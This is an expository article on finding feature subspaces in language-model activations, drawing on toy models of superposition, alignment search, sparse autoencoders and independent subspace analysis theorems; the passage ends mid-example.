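# Recovering feature subspaces from model activations alone

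## What is observed and what is hidden

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in this field analyze activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer and token position (a token is a word or piece of a word). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, each of these vectors has 1,536 unlabeled entries.

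One hypothesis is that each of these vectors is a sum of parts. One part might represent the current word, another the previous word, and another the position in the text. Each part would lie in its own subspace of the activation space, at right angles to all the others. If so, the subspaces would be natural units for describing the model, much as variables are for describing a computer program. Researchers can record as many activations as they like, but they cannot observe the parts separately, and they have no correct set of subspaces to compare a method's results with.

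### Activations, features and subspaces

Most of this work looks at the residual stream of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its content at any point is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head (a component that moves information from one token position to another) often works in a subspace of only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other. This is a reason to expect some subspace structure,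 but it is far from proof. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so those neurons can't all write to separate subspaces.

A subspace is everything one can reach by adding up multiples of a few chosen directions, and mathematicians call it the span of those directions. A plane through the origin of ordinary three-dimensional space is an example. Nothing in the architecture forces such subspaces to line up with the individual coordinates. Rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model behaves exactly as before. (In practice the coordinates do carry some special significance, an effect that *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally traces to Adam, an algorithm for adjusting the weights in training.)

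A search for subspaces therefore has to range over rotations, which it can do using an orthogonal matrix R, meaning one that satisfies RᵀR = I. Multiplying by R rotates or reflects the space while preserving all lengths and angles. Splitting the rotated coordinates into blocks then gives one subspace per block, each orthogonal to the others. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, call the matrix together with the list of block sizes a partition.

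The subspaces might contain features, which are the starting point for most work in the field. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being about music or the subject of the sentence being Alice. In the basic picture, the model represents each feature as a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write Wᵢ for the direction of feature i and xᵢ for how strongly the feature is present, so the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The step from features to activation is linear, but the features themselves can be very complicated functions of the text.

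A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with d. A model can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) takes the toy model in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition and sorts its solutions by how many features are represented. The directions can all be orthogonal until the features outnumber the dimensions, after which some must overlap. There are subspaces to find only if features overlap just within groups, and the groups are orthogonal to each other.

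Orthogonality is a fact about angles. Independence is a fact about data, and it is easy to confuse the two. Two parts of an activation are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Mutual information measures the departure from this. It is the entropy (roughly, the uncertainty) of each part, added up, minus the entropy of the two taken together:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

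The mutual information between A and B, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, is zero exactly when A and B are independent. The same formula applied to more than two parts gives the total correlation. Orthogonality does not imply independence, since two orthogonal coordinates that always take the same value are maximally dependent. A researcher can estimate dependence from a sample of activations, but cannot measure the angle between two feature directions without first identifying them.

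### When the embedding matrix is known

In the toy model the hidden part is visible by construction. The experimenter draws a feature vector x with z entries between 0 and 1, most of them zero, squeezes it into a shorter vector h, and trains the network to restore it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector h has d entries, where d is less than z. The embedding matrix W has d rows and z columns, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W and b until x′ is close to x, and each column of W is then the direction of one feature. The ground truth consists of the feature values x and the matrix W.

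Suppose d is 3 and z is 5. One group of related features has the columns (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0), and another has (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). If the second feature is present at strength 0.7 and the fifth at 0.4, the activation is (−0.35, 0.61, −0.4). The subspace of a group is the span of its columns. The first group spans the horizontal plane and the second spans the vertical axis, so we can find both subspaces from the columns without any activations.

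The recipe works at any size. Huang and Hahn trained a toy model with 40 features, split into two groups of 20, in 12 dimensions. A quarter of the time, no feature in a group was active. Otherwise, one randomly chosen feature in the group took a value between 0 and 1. The trained model left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. In WᵀW, the table of inner products between all pairs of feature directions, every entry for a pair of features from different groups was zero, so the grouping is visible in W itself. The singular values of a group's columns show how many dimensions those columns occupy, which was five for each group. The two groups together therefore used 10 of the 12 dimensions.

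Ground truth also lets us check a partition from any other source without having to judge whether its subspaces look sensible. If the partition is right, the rows of the product RW that belong to one subspace have nonzero entries only in the columns of one group.

### Why a real model offers no such comparison

With a real model, both factors on the right of h = Wx are missing.

Nobody has a ground-truth list of a model's features, which is why Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data for x. They also did not settle on a general definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then so do arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes those that a model has learned but people do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure useful for predicting how proteins fold. The third definition, which they had in mind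 as they wrote, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular, and it also does not help list the features of a particular model.

W is not among the stored parameters. A transformer has a token embedding matrix with one vector per vocabulary entry, but by the middle layers the residual stream also contains the added outputs of many nonlinear computations. No weight matrix has one column for each feature of the result. W and x also cannot be recovered from their product alone, because Wx = (WA⁻¹)(Ax) for any invertible matrix A, so a different list of features with different directions produces exactly the same activations. Choosing between these factorizations from the data requires some assumption about x.

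Human labels used to fill in x are hypotheses about it. For example, we could mark every sentence whose subject is Alice and treat the mark as an entry of x. But the model may represent something narrower or broader, or distinguish two things that people treat as one.

Accurate reconstruction of the activations does not show that a method has found the true features either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated synthetic activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (networks that rebuild an activation from a few active directions out of a large learned set) on these activations. Matching Pursuit autoencoders improved their reconstructions by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, although they reconstructed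 the activations poorly. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, the researchers could have compared only the reconstructions, which would have led them to choose the wrong autoencoder.

The same gap affects the scores that researchers use in place of ground truth. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks several of these scores on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic model, because researchers can compute an autoencoder's true quality only on a synthetic model. Two popular scores cannot be checked this way, because one needs real text and the other needs a real language model to intervene on.

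### What each kind of access lets one conclude

Ground truth gives the firmest test of whether a method found the right subspaces, but only for a synthetic model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. They reason that an autoencoder that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because features in real activations may not be linear directions.

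Without ground truth, a researcher can still propose a hypothesis and test it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as "what-then-where" because the researcher first guesses the algorithm, then looks for its variables in the activations.

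The researcher writes a small program that solves the same task as the network and has named intermediate variables. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the researcher runs the program on the base with one variable set to its value on the source, which gives a predicted output. The researcher then runs the network on both inputs, rotates both activations with R, copies the block of coordinates meant to hold the variable from the source into the base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights frozen, to make the network's outputs match the predictions. The share of cases in which they match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

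A two-neuron network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, but its weights rotate the input plane by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both inputs and the first input lies along a direction that matches neither neuron. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), copying the first input from source to base should change the answer from false to true. Copying the first neuron instead gives an output of −0.26, which counts as false because it is not above zero. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation gives 0.08, which counts as true.

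On a harder task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found a perfect match between the network and a program that checks each pair for equality separately, while a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached an accuracy of only 0.60.

A high score is evidence that, in the cases tested, this subspace plays the causal role of this variable. It is weaker evidence that the variable is the right description of the subspace. Geiger and colleagues also found a perfect match in BERT, an earlier language model, for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as *dog* entails *mammal*. They then applied a second rotation inside that subspace and could split it almost perfectly into two blocks, one for the identity of each word. The subspace encoded the identities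 of the two words rather than the relation between them. (The equality subspace in the other experiment did not split into the identities of the objects.) A large enough hidden layer can also inflate the score. On untrained random networks, DAS failed at small sizes, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

Later versions automate more of the search. The original method needed trial and error to find how many dimensions a variable takes up, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this with a mask learned in training. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the trial and error but scores the resulting rotation on interventions held out from training. A person still has to supply the variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*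 (2025) gives each named variable its own subspace and adds one more for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. That is reasonable for a small network with a complete program to match it. In a language model with only two or three named variables, the extra subspace would take up most of the space, and much of the activity in it surely does affect behaviour.

A method that uses only activations doesn't need anyone to name variables in advance, so it can search the whole space and find a variable that no one had thought to look for. However, it can measure only how the activations are distributed, such as which directions vary together, where points cluster, and how much one block reveals about another. From this it can show directly, for instance, that the blocks of one partition depend on each other less than the blocks of another partition do. Showing that the model uses a block as a unit,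 or that the block means "previous word", requires further evidence.

Researchers search for feature subspaces in three main ways. The first is to find a rotation that makes the blocks of coordinates as independent of each other as possible, which is the aim of independent subspace analysis and, roughly, of Huang and Hahn's neighbor distance minimization (NDM). The second is to learn a large set of sparse features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then group related ones. The third is to use local sets of directions instead of a single global set. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models the activations as thousands of local clusters, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation.

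## Why a model might give each feature group its own subspace

Searching for subspaces is of little use unless training tends to produce them. Huang and Hahn argue that it does if the model's features come in groups of a certain kind.

### What counts as a feature group

A feature group is a set of features of which at most one is active at a time, and which is independent of the other groups. If features i and j belong to the same group, xᵢ and xⱼ are never both above zero. If A and B are different groups, and x_A and x_B are the lists of their feature values, then

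p(x_A, x_B) = p(x_A) p(x_B)

With more than two groups, the joint distribution has to factor into all of them at once.

Huang and Hahn think such groups are very common in language models. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "cat". If the subject of the sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob, and if two digits add up to 5, they don't add up to 6. Huang and Hahn compare a group to a variable in a program, which can take many values but only one at a time.

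The possible values of the previous token are mutually exclusive, since every position after the first has exactly one previous token. But the previous token is not independent of everything else, because after "New" the current token is much more likely to be "York". The subject's name is a slightly worse fit, because a subject can contain two names, as in "Alice and Bob left early", and because the name makes some later pronouns more likely than others.

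A city's country and continent are an even harder case. Countries are mutually exclusive, and so are continents, apart from a few cases such as Istanbul, which lies on two continents. Suppose a text mentions cities in France, Germany, Japan and India equally often. The country has an entropy of 2 bits and the continent has 1 bit, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits because the country determines the continent. Their mutual information is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, the continent's entire entropy, so they can't be two separate groups. They can't form a single group either, because "France" and "Europe" are active together. We could count only the countries as features and treat "Europe" as whatever the directions for France and Germany have in common, but then the continent lies inside the country's subspace and has none of its own.

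### Exclusive features and sparse features

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models used superposition only when the features were sparse, meaning each was zero most of the time. Huang and Hahn suggest that mutual exclusiveness could be the more fundamental condition.

The difference shows up in the main toy model, which has two groups of 20 features, with each feature active on 3.75% of inputs. Two features from different groups are active together on 0.14% of inputs, and two from the same group never are. If all 40 features were just as sparse but independent of each other, the average number active would still be 1.5. But every pair would be active together on 0.14% of inputs, and three or more features would be active on about 19% of inputs, which can't happen with two exclusive groups. With sparsity alone, every pair is equally likely to be active together, so there is no reason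 for any particular set of features to share a subspace.

### Why training would separate the groups

Mutually exclusive features can share dimensions with little error. The group of three features in the earlier example has directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 0.6, the activation is (0.6, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the three features fit into two dimensions with no error.

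Features that co-occur interfere with each other. If the second feature is also active at 0.6, the activation becomes (0.3, 0.52), and the network restores both features at half their true strength. If all three are active at 0.6, they cancel out and the activation is zero. The network can also restore the wrong feature, which Huang and Hahn illustrate with five features in a plane. If the directions are evenly spaced and the two features on either side of a third are active, their sum points along the third, so the network mostly restores a feature that was absent.

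Sharing a subspace still causes some interference in a large group. In five dimensions, at most ten directions can have no positive dot products with each other, so in a group of 20, some features must make others look slightly active. The offsets b can subtract this interference, but they also lower the values of features that are present.

Overlap between groups causes much more error than overlap within a group. When one group in the main toy model is active, the other is active 75% of the time, so any overlap between them would cause errors on a large share of inputs. Training to reduce the error therefore pushes the directions of different groups towards right angles and leaves superposition inside the groups.

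This argument also assumes that there are enough dimensions for all the groups and that training rewards the network for preserving the features. The toy objective rewards this by design, but language models are trained to predict the next token.

### How the toy models turned out

The two groups in the main run were exactly orthogonal, as expected. Huang and Hahn then varied how often each group was silent, keeping the 40 features and 12 dimensions. When the groups were silent 0%, 50% and 75% of the time, the trained models left 2.8%, 2.8% and 3.5% of the variance unexplained. The main run left 5.9% unexplained and two dimensions unused, so it had probably reached a suboptimal solution.

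At 75% silence, the two groups were no longer exactly orthogonal, although features from different groups still overlapped less than features from the same group. The argument predicts this, because the two groups are active together on only 6% of inputs in that run, compared with 56% in the main run, so there is much less pressure to keep them apart.

A model may also have too few dimensions to give every group its own subspace. Huang and Hahn trained models on four groups, two with 5 features and two with 15, with each group inactive on a quarter of inputs. With 12 dimensions, the model left 6.6% of the variance unexplained. With 10, it superposed the two groups of 15 on each other, and the unexplained variance rose to 16.6%. Huang and Hahn attribute this to how often each feature is active. A feature in a group of 15 is active on 5% of inputs, compared with 15% for a feature in a group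 of 5, so errors on it add less to the loss.

With 16 dimensions, the error fell to 1.6% and some features became orthogonal to others in their own group. If all the features in each group became orthogonal to one another, one could no longer tell from W which features belonged together, only from how they co-occur in the data.

The structure survived in larger toy models. Two groups of 80 features in 32 dimensions left 2.5% unexplained, and four groups with 400 features between them in 64 dimensions left 3.3%. The groups were clearly orthogonal in both. (NDM later recovered these groups, exactly or nearly, from the activations alone.)

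### Transformers trained to predict

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether next-token prediction also leads to orthogonal subspaces. They generated training data from five small random processes, or factors, running in parallel. Three factors have three hidden states each. At every step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The process then emits one of three symbols, which matches the new state 60% of the time. The other two factors are processes that a single quantum bit can generate, and each emits one of four symbols.

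The five symbols together determine one token out of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432. For example, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1 become token 200. The transformer receives only token 200, and nothing in its input marks the five symbols.

To predict the next token well, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. A factor with three states has three probabilities that add up to 1, so they vary in two dimensions. The quantum factors also need two dimensions each. A joint representation, which tracks every combination across the five factors, has 3⁵ = 243 numbers and varies in 242 dimensions. A factored representation, which keeps each factor in its own orthogonal subspace, needs only 10 dimensions.

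The factored version loses nothing if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the tokens, the state of one factor gives no further information about the others.

A factor is similar to a feature group. Only one of its hidden states can hold at a time, and the possible probabilities fill a triangle with one state at each corner. The triangle lies in a plane, as do the three toy directions at 120 degrees. However, the network is usually uncertain about the state, so its activations can fall anywhere in the triangle, whereas the toy activations all lie along three lines.

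Shai and colleagues located the subspaces with a method that requires knowing the factors. They held the symbols of four factors fixed, varied the fifth, and subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, and took the leading directions as the fifth factor's subspace. They point out that finding such subspaces without supervision will require new tools.

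The main transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. Capturing 95% of the variance in its activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions, more than this network had, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

The five factors' subspaces had 14 dimensions in total, while the activations from all five together took up 12. Shai and colleagues treat this near-match as a test of orthogonality, but two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions without being orthogonal. Their other measure, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, is better evidence. It is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. When they compared only the two leading directions of each factor, the overlap was substantial before training and fell sharply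 for all ten pairs. Further directions continued to overlap, though they carried little of the variance.

The separation began in the token embedding, before the first layer. The trained embedding matrix had about 12 important directions, as expected, since telling three symbols apart takes two dimensions, telling four apart takes three, and 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

The effect was less sharp in recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them to represent the same data, but one with 64 used about 16.

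In the toy models, superposition inside a group saves space and relaxes when there is more of it, but in the transformers, each factor stayed in roughly two dimensions even when hundreds were free. Shai and colleagues' explanation is that the overlap is useful in itself because the angles carry meaning, in that contexts with similar activations lead to similar predictions. If the same holds in language models, groups should stay compact even where space is plentiful.

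### Correlated and hierarchical concepts

Real concepts often depend on each other, as in the examples of adjacent words and of countries and continents. Shai and colleagues tested two kinds of dependence.

In one experiment, the factors formed a chain in which the symbols emitted earlier in the chain changed the behaviour of the factors further down. The activations again collapsed to 10 dimensions, and a linear map recovered the state probabilities of all five factors. The factors remain conditionally independent because each token reveals all five symbols, and the symbols reveal which rules were in force. But their states are correlated across the data, so a transformer can apparently keep factors in separate subspaces even when their states are statistically dependent. A method that looks for independent blocks using only the activations might therefore merge two such subspaces or mix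 their directions.

In the other experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which breaks conditional independence. If a token is surprising given what we know about one factor, it is more likely to be noise, so we should also give it less weight as evidence about the other four. A factored representation can't fully capture this dependence between factors.

Even so, at every noise level tested, up to 50%, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed near 10. With 10% or more, the number of dimensions grew again as training continued, although even at 50% the variance was spread more like that of the factored representation than that of the joint one.

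Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. There is strong evidence that networks find a low-dimensional solution first, but it is less clear what this implies for a language model. Real text is probably closer to the noisy data than to the chain, since a word seldom reveals the exact state of every factor behind it. The networks trained on noisy data also moved away from the factored form when training continued for long enough, and language models train for a very long time. On the other hand, the joint representation quickly becomes impossible as factors are added. Twenty factors with three states each would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, compared with 40 for the factored version. A large model therefore has to factor most of the structure in its data or leave it out.

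None of this gives the continent a subspace separate from the country's, because the country determines the continent, whereas each factor in the chain had some randomness of its own.

### Irreducible features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) approach the same question differently, by asking when a feature that occupies several dimensions is a single feature and when it is several smaller ones. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a vector to some inputs, and they call the feature active on those inputs. To test whether a feature can be split into smaller ones, they rotate and shift the vectors and divide the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift makes it either separable or a mixture.

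It is separable if the two parts are independent when the feature is active:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example. It is a mixture if, for some fraction w of the inputs on which it is active, b is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs never produce the same vectors:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

Here δ(b) puts all the probability on b = 0, and w lies strictly between 0 and 1. This condition is meant to exclude features that are active at different times. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

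Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin flat band:

M_ε(f) = max over v, c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v and the number c set the angle and position of the band, and ε sets its width. A low separability index or a high mixture index suggests that the feature is reducible.

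Huang and Hahn write that each feature group can be thought of as one irreducible feature in this sense. A group passes the separability test, since exclusive features that share dimensions don't split into independent parts, but it fails the mixture test. In the group with three directions in a plane, the second coordinate is exactly zero whenever the first feature is active. If the three features are equally common, that is a third of the time the group is active. Engels and colleagues' own example of a mixture, a code for dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed, is a typical feature group.

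The disagreement matters less for large groups. If n equally common features lie in k dimensions with no special alignment, a flat slice through the origin can contain k − 1 of their directions. That is 4 out of 20 (20%) for a group in Huang and Hahn's main toy model, but only about 0.1% for a group of 50,000 features in 64 dimensions. A group that large could look irreducible on the softened scores even though it strictly isn't. Independent subspace analysis avoids the conflict because it calls a block "irreducible" if it can't be split into independent parts.

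Days of the week are a borderline case between a group of exclusive features and a single multidimensional feature. In GPT-2, a small early language model, Engels and colleagues found the seven days arranged in a circle, with a further direction for intensity, so the shape resembles a cone. Seven lines fanning out from a point would be a feature group much like those in the toy models. But in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, "very late on Monday" produces an activation shifted from Monday towards Tuesday. A single two-dimensional feature describes that shift better than a list of seven exclusive features.

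Both definitions are purely statistical, so neither requires the model to use the group or feature as a unit. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their definition, and it applies equally to feature groups.

### More groups than dimensions

If the subspaces are exactly orthogonal, their dimensions can't add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, could fit at most 24 groups of 32 dimensions each. A language model probably needs more variables than that.

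Engels and colleagues propose that a model's activations are sums of many more irreducible features than there are dimensions, in subspaces that are only nearly orthogonal. Two subspaces are δ-orthogonal if no unit vector in one has an inner product greater than δ, in absolute value, with a unit vector in the other. They prove that a space of d dimensions has room for at least

(1/m) exp(C d δ² / m²)

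such subspaces of dimension m, where C is a constant. The number grows exponentially with d, but large subspaces are costly, since going from one dimension to four divides the exponent by 16. Their upper bound is far higher than this, so the true capacity is uncertain.

If this picture is right, no rotation gives every group its own block of coordinates. The toy models show how that can happen, both when there are too few dimensions and when groups are inactive most of the time. Most concepts in text are inactive on most tokens. Few tokens involve both days of the week and dog breeds, for example, so overlap between those two groups would seldom cause errors. But the previous token, the current token and the position are relevant almost everywhere, so overlap between them would cause errors constantly.

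So it is reasonable to expect nearly orthogonal subspaces for the few groups that are almost always active, and shared dimensions for the many rare ones. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that their method assumes strong orthogonality, and list this as one possible reason why some of the smaller subspaces they found in GPT-2 had no clear interpretation. A single subspace in an orthogonal partition could well contain several rare groups.

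## When activations determine the subspaces

Suppose a model's activations are sums of independent parts, each in its own subspace. A different set of subspaces might still account for the same distribution of activations, in which case no method could tell from activations alone which set is correct, even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it.

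### Gaussian activations

The subspaces are not identifiable if the activations follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, the d-dimensional version of the bell curve with the same spread in every direction. With unit variance, its density is

p(h) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖h‖²/2)

This density depends only on the length of h, which rotations preserve, so Rh has the same distribution as h for every orthogonal matrix R. The density is also a product of one factor per coordinate, so the coordinates are independent before and after any rotation. Every partition therefore has a total correlation of zero, whatever its rotation and block sizes. The model might use one plane for the subject and another for the previous word, but the activations would contain no information about which planes those are.

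A stretched Gaussian has the same problem. PCA finds the axes of the ellipsoid, and the coordinates along them are independent, but infinitely many other coordinate systems also give independent coordinates. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states that, in general, if Y has independent Gaussian components of equal variance, then BY also has independent components for any matrix B such that BBᵀ is diagonal. Such a B can rotate Y in any way before rescaling the coordinates.

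### Two circles

Variance can also be uninformative when the subspaces are identifiable. Consider the activation

h = (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b)

where a and b are independent angles, each uniform around the circle. The angle a could be the day of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle, and b the month. The right partition puts the first two coordinates in one plane and the last two in another.

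The average of cos² a is 1/2 and the average of cos a sin a is 0. Products of coordinates from different circles also average 0, so the covariance matrix is I/2. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA could return any set of perpendicular axes.

The squares of the coordinates do reveal the planes. Since cos² a sin² a averages 1/8,

Cov(cos² a, sin² a) = 1/8 − 1/4 = −1/8

Cov(cos² a, cos² b) = 0

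The covariance is negative within a circle because the two squares add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls.

Suppose we rotate by 45 degrees in the plane of the first and third coordinates, which gives u = (cos a + cos b)/√2 and v = (cos a − cos b)/√2. These are still uncorrelated and have variance 1/2. But the covariance of u² and v² is 1/16 − 1/4 = −3/16, so the blocks (u, sin a) and (v, sin b) depend on each other, and a method that measures dependence can rule out this partition.

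The covariance of two squares involves products of four coordinates, while PCA uses only products of two. In a Gaussian, the mean and covariance matrix determine all the higher averages, so those averages add no information.

Even in the two-circle example, the data leave some choices open. Adding a constant to the angle a rotates the first circle onto itself, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane work equally well. The order of the two planes is also arbitrary.

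### Independent subspace analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for coordinates that are mutually independent. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) restates ICA's central theorem, due to Comon. If the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent variables, at most one of them Gaussian, then any linear map that makes the coordinates independent recovers the original variables, up to their order and scale.

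The two-circle data have no such coordinates, because any two coordinates of the same circle depend on each other. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, ran three ICA algorithms 100 times each on mixtures of a two-dimensional block and a one-dimensional block. None of them recovered the original mixing matrix in any run. Two of the algorithms did separate the blocks, though they returned the coordinates in the wrong order. (*Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* describes when this happens.)

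Independent subspace analysis (ISA) allows for blocks. In Theis's terms, Y is an independent component of X if some invertible matrix A gives X = A(Y, Z), with Y and Z independent. A random vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. An ISA of X is an invertible matrix W for which

WX = (S₁, …, S_k)

where the blocks Sᵢ are independent and irreducible. Without irreducibility, the whole of X would count as a solution with one block, and merging any two blocks of a solution would give another. Nobody has to choose the block sizes in advance. If X itself is irreducible, the answer is a single block.

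The blocks have to be jointly independent. Theis's definition requires only that each pair of blocks be independent, which isn't enough in general. If x and y are independent fair coin flips recorded as +1 or −1, then x, y and xy are pairwise independent, but any two determine the third. When blocks must be jointly independent, these three variables form a single irreducible three-dimensional block.

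A feature group like those in the toy models is irreducible in this sense. Its activations lie on a few lines through the origin, one for each feature. If the group split into two independent parts, every value of one part could occur with every value of the other, so the activations would fill at least a two-dimensional patch. The group is irreducible even if its features are orthogonal to each other, as some were in the 16-dimensional toy model.

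### The uniqueness theorems

Theis stated the main result for blocks of any size. Suppose that h has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component. If

Wh = (S₁, …, S_k) and W′h = (S′₁, …, S′_m)

are both ISAs of h, then k = m and, once we put the blocks in matching order, S′ᵢ = BᵢSᵢ for some invertible matrix Bᵢ.

So the distribution of h determines the number of blocks, the dimension of each, and the subspace each occupies, but not the order of the blocks or the coordinates inside each one.

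Theis gave only a short sketch of the proof. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) gives a fuller sketch, presenting irreducibility as the key condition and placing no restriction on block sizes. In *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, Gutch and Theis (2012) proved uniqueness for any random vector with finite covariance. They stress that the subspace dimensions are also unique, so estimating them is meaningful.

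Two independent Gaussian coordinates are each irreducible because each is one-dimensional, but after rescaling them to equal variance, any rotation of the pair gives another valid ISA. Theis therefore pools all the Gaussian components into one part. The solution is then unique whenever the covariance is finite, with no other condition, except that any invertible change of coordinates is also allowed inside the Gaussian part.

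The pooled part has to contain every Gaussian independent component. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, proved that the split into Gaussian and non-Gaussian subspaces is unique exactly when the non-Gaussian subspace has the smallest possible dimension. If a Gaussian component remained in the non-Gaussian subspace, we could swap it for another from the pool and get a different subspace. A direction along which the data look Gaussian can stay in the non-Gaussian subspace if the data along it depend on the rest.

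The main toy model satisfies these conditions. Its feature values lie between 0 and 1, so no direction is Gaussian and the covariance is finite. The two groups are independent, and each is irreducible. The model's activations therefore determine both five-dimensional subspaces. The two unused dimensions carry no data, so a method can assign them to either block. This is consistent with Huang and Hahn's partition of the model into two blocks of six dimensions.

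### Why the proof works

The argument is easiest to follow with two independent variables, s₁ and s₂, each with unit variance and a smooth density. The logarithm of their joint density is a sum:

log p(s₁, s₂) = log p₁(s₁) + log p₂(s₂)

Let c₁(s₁) and c₂(s₂) be the second derivatives of the two terms, which measure how sharply each term curves. The mixed second derivative is zero because no term involves both variables. Theis (2004) used this fact to give a short proof of the ICA theorem in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*.

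If we rotate the coordinates by an angle θ, the mixed derivative becomes, up to sign,

(c₁(s₁) − c₂(s₂)) sin θ cos θ

For the new coordinates to be independent, this must be zero at every point. It is zero if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, but then the rotation only reorders the variables or flips their signs. Otherwise, c₁(s₁) must equal c₂(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂. Since s₁ can change while s₂ stays fixed, c₁ and c₂ must both be constant. A log density with constant curvature is a parabola, so both variables are Gaussian.

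The argument for blocks is similar. Suppose two ISAs of the same data disagree, so that a block of one lies partly in several blocks of the other. The curvature can't mix directions from different blocks of either ISA. If only some of the block's directions fit inside a single block of the other ISA, the block would split into independent parts, which contradicts irreducibility. If the blocks meet at an oblique angle, the curvature in one block must match the curvature in others that vary independently of it, so the curvature must be constant and the block is Gaussian.

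The full proofs use the characteristic function, the average of exp(i t·X) as a function of t, so they don't require smooth densities. This function exists for every distribution and, like a density, factors when blocks are independent. Finite covariance ensures that it has the second derivatives used in the proofs.

### Independent parts at an angle

Nothing in the theorems requires the subspaces to be orthogonal. For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and suppose a model writes them along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is

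h = (s₁ + 0.6 s₂, 0.8 s₂)

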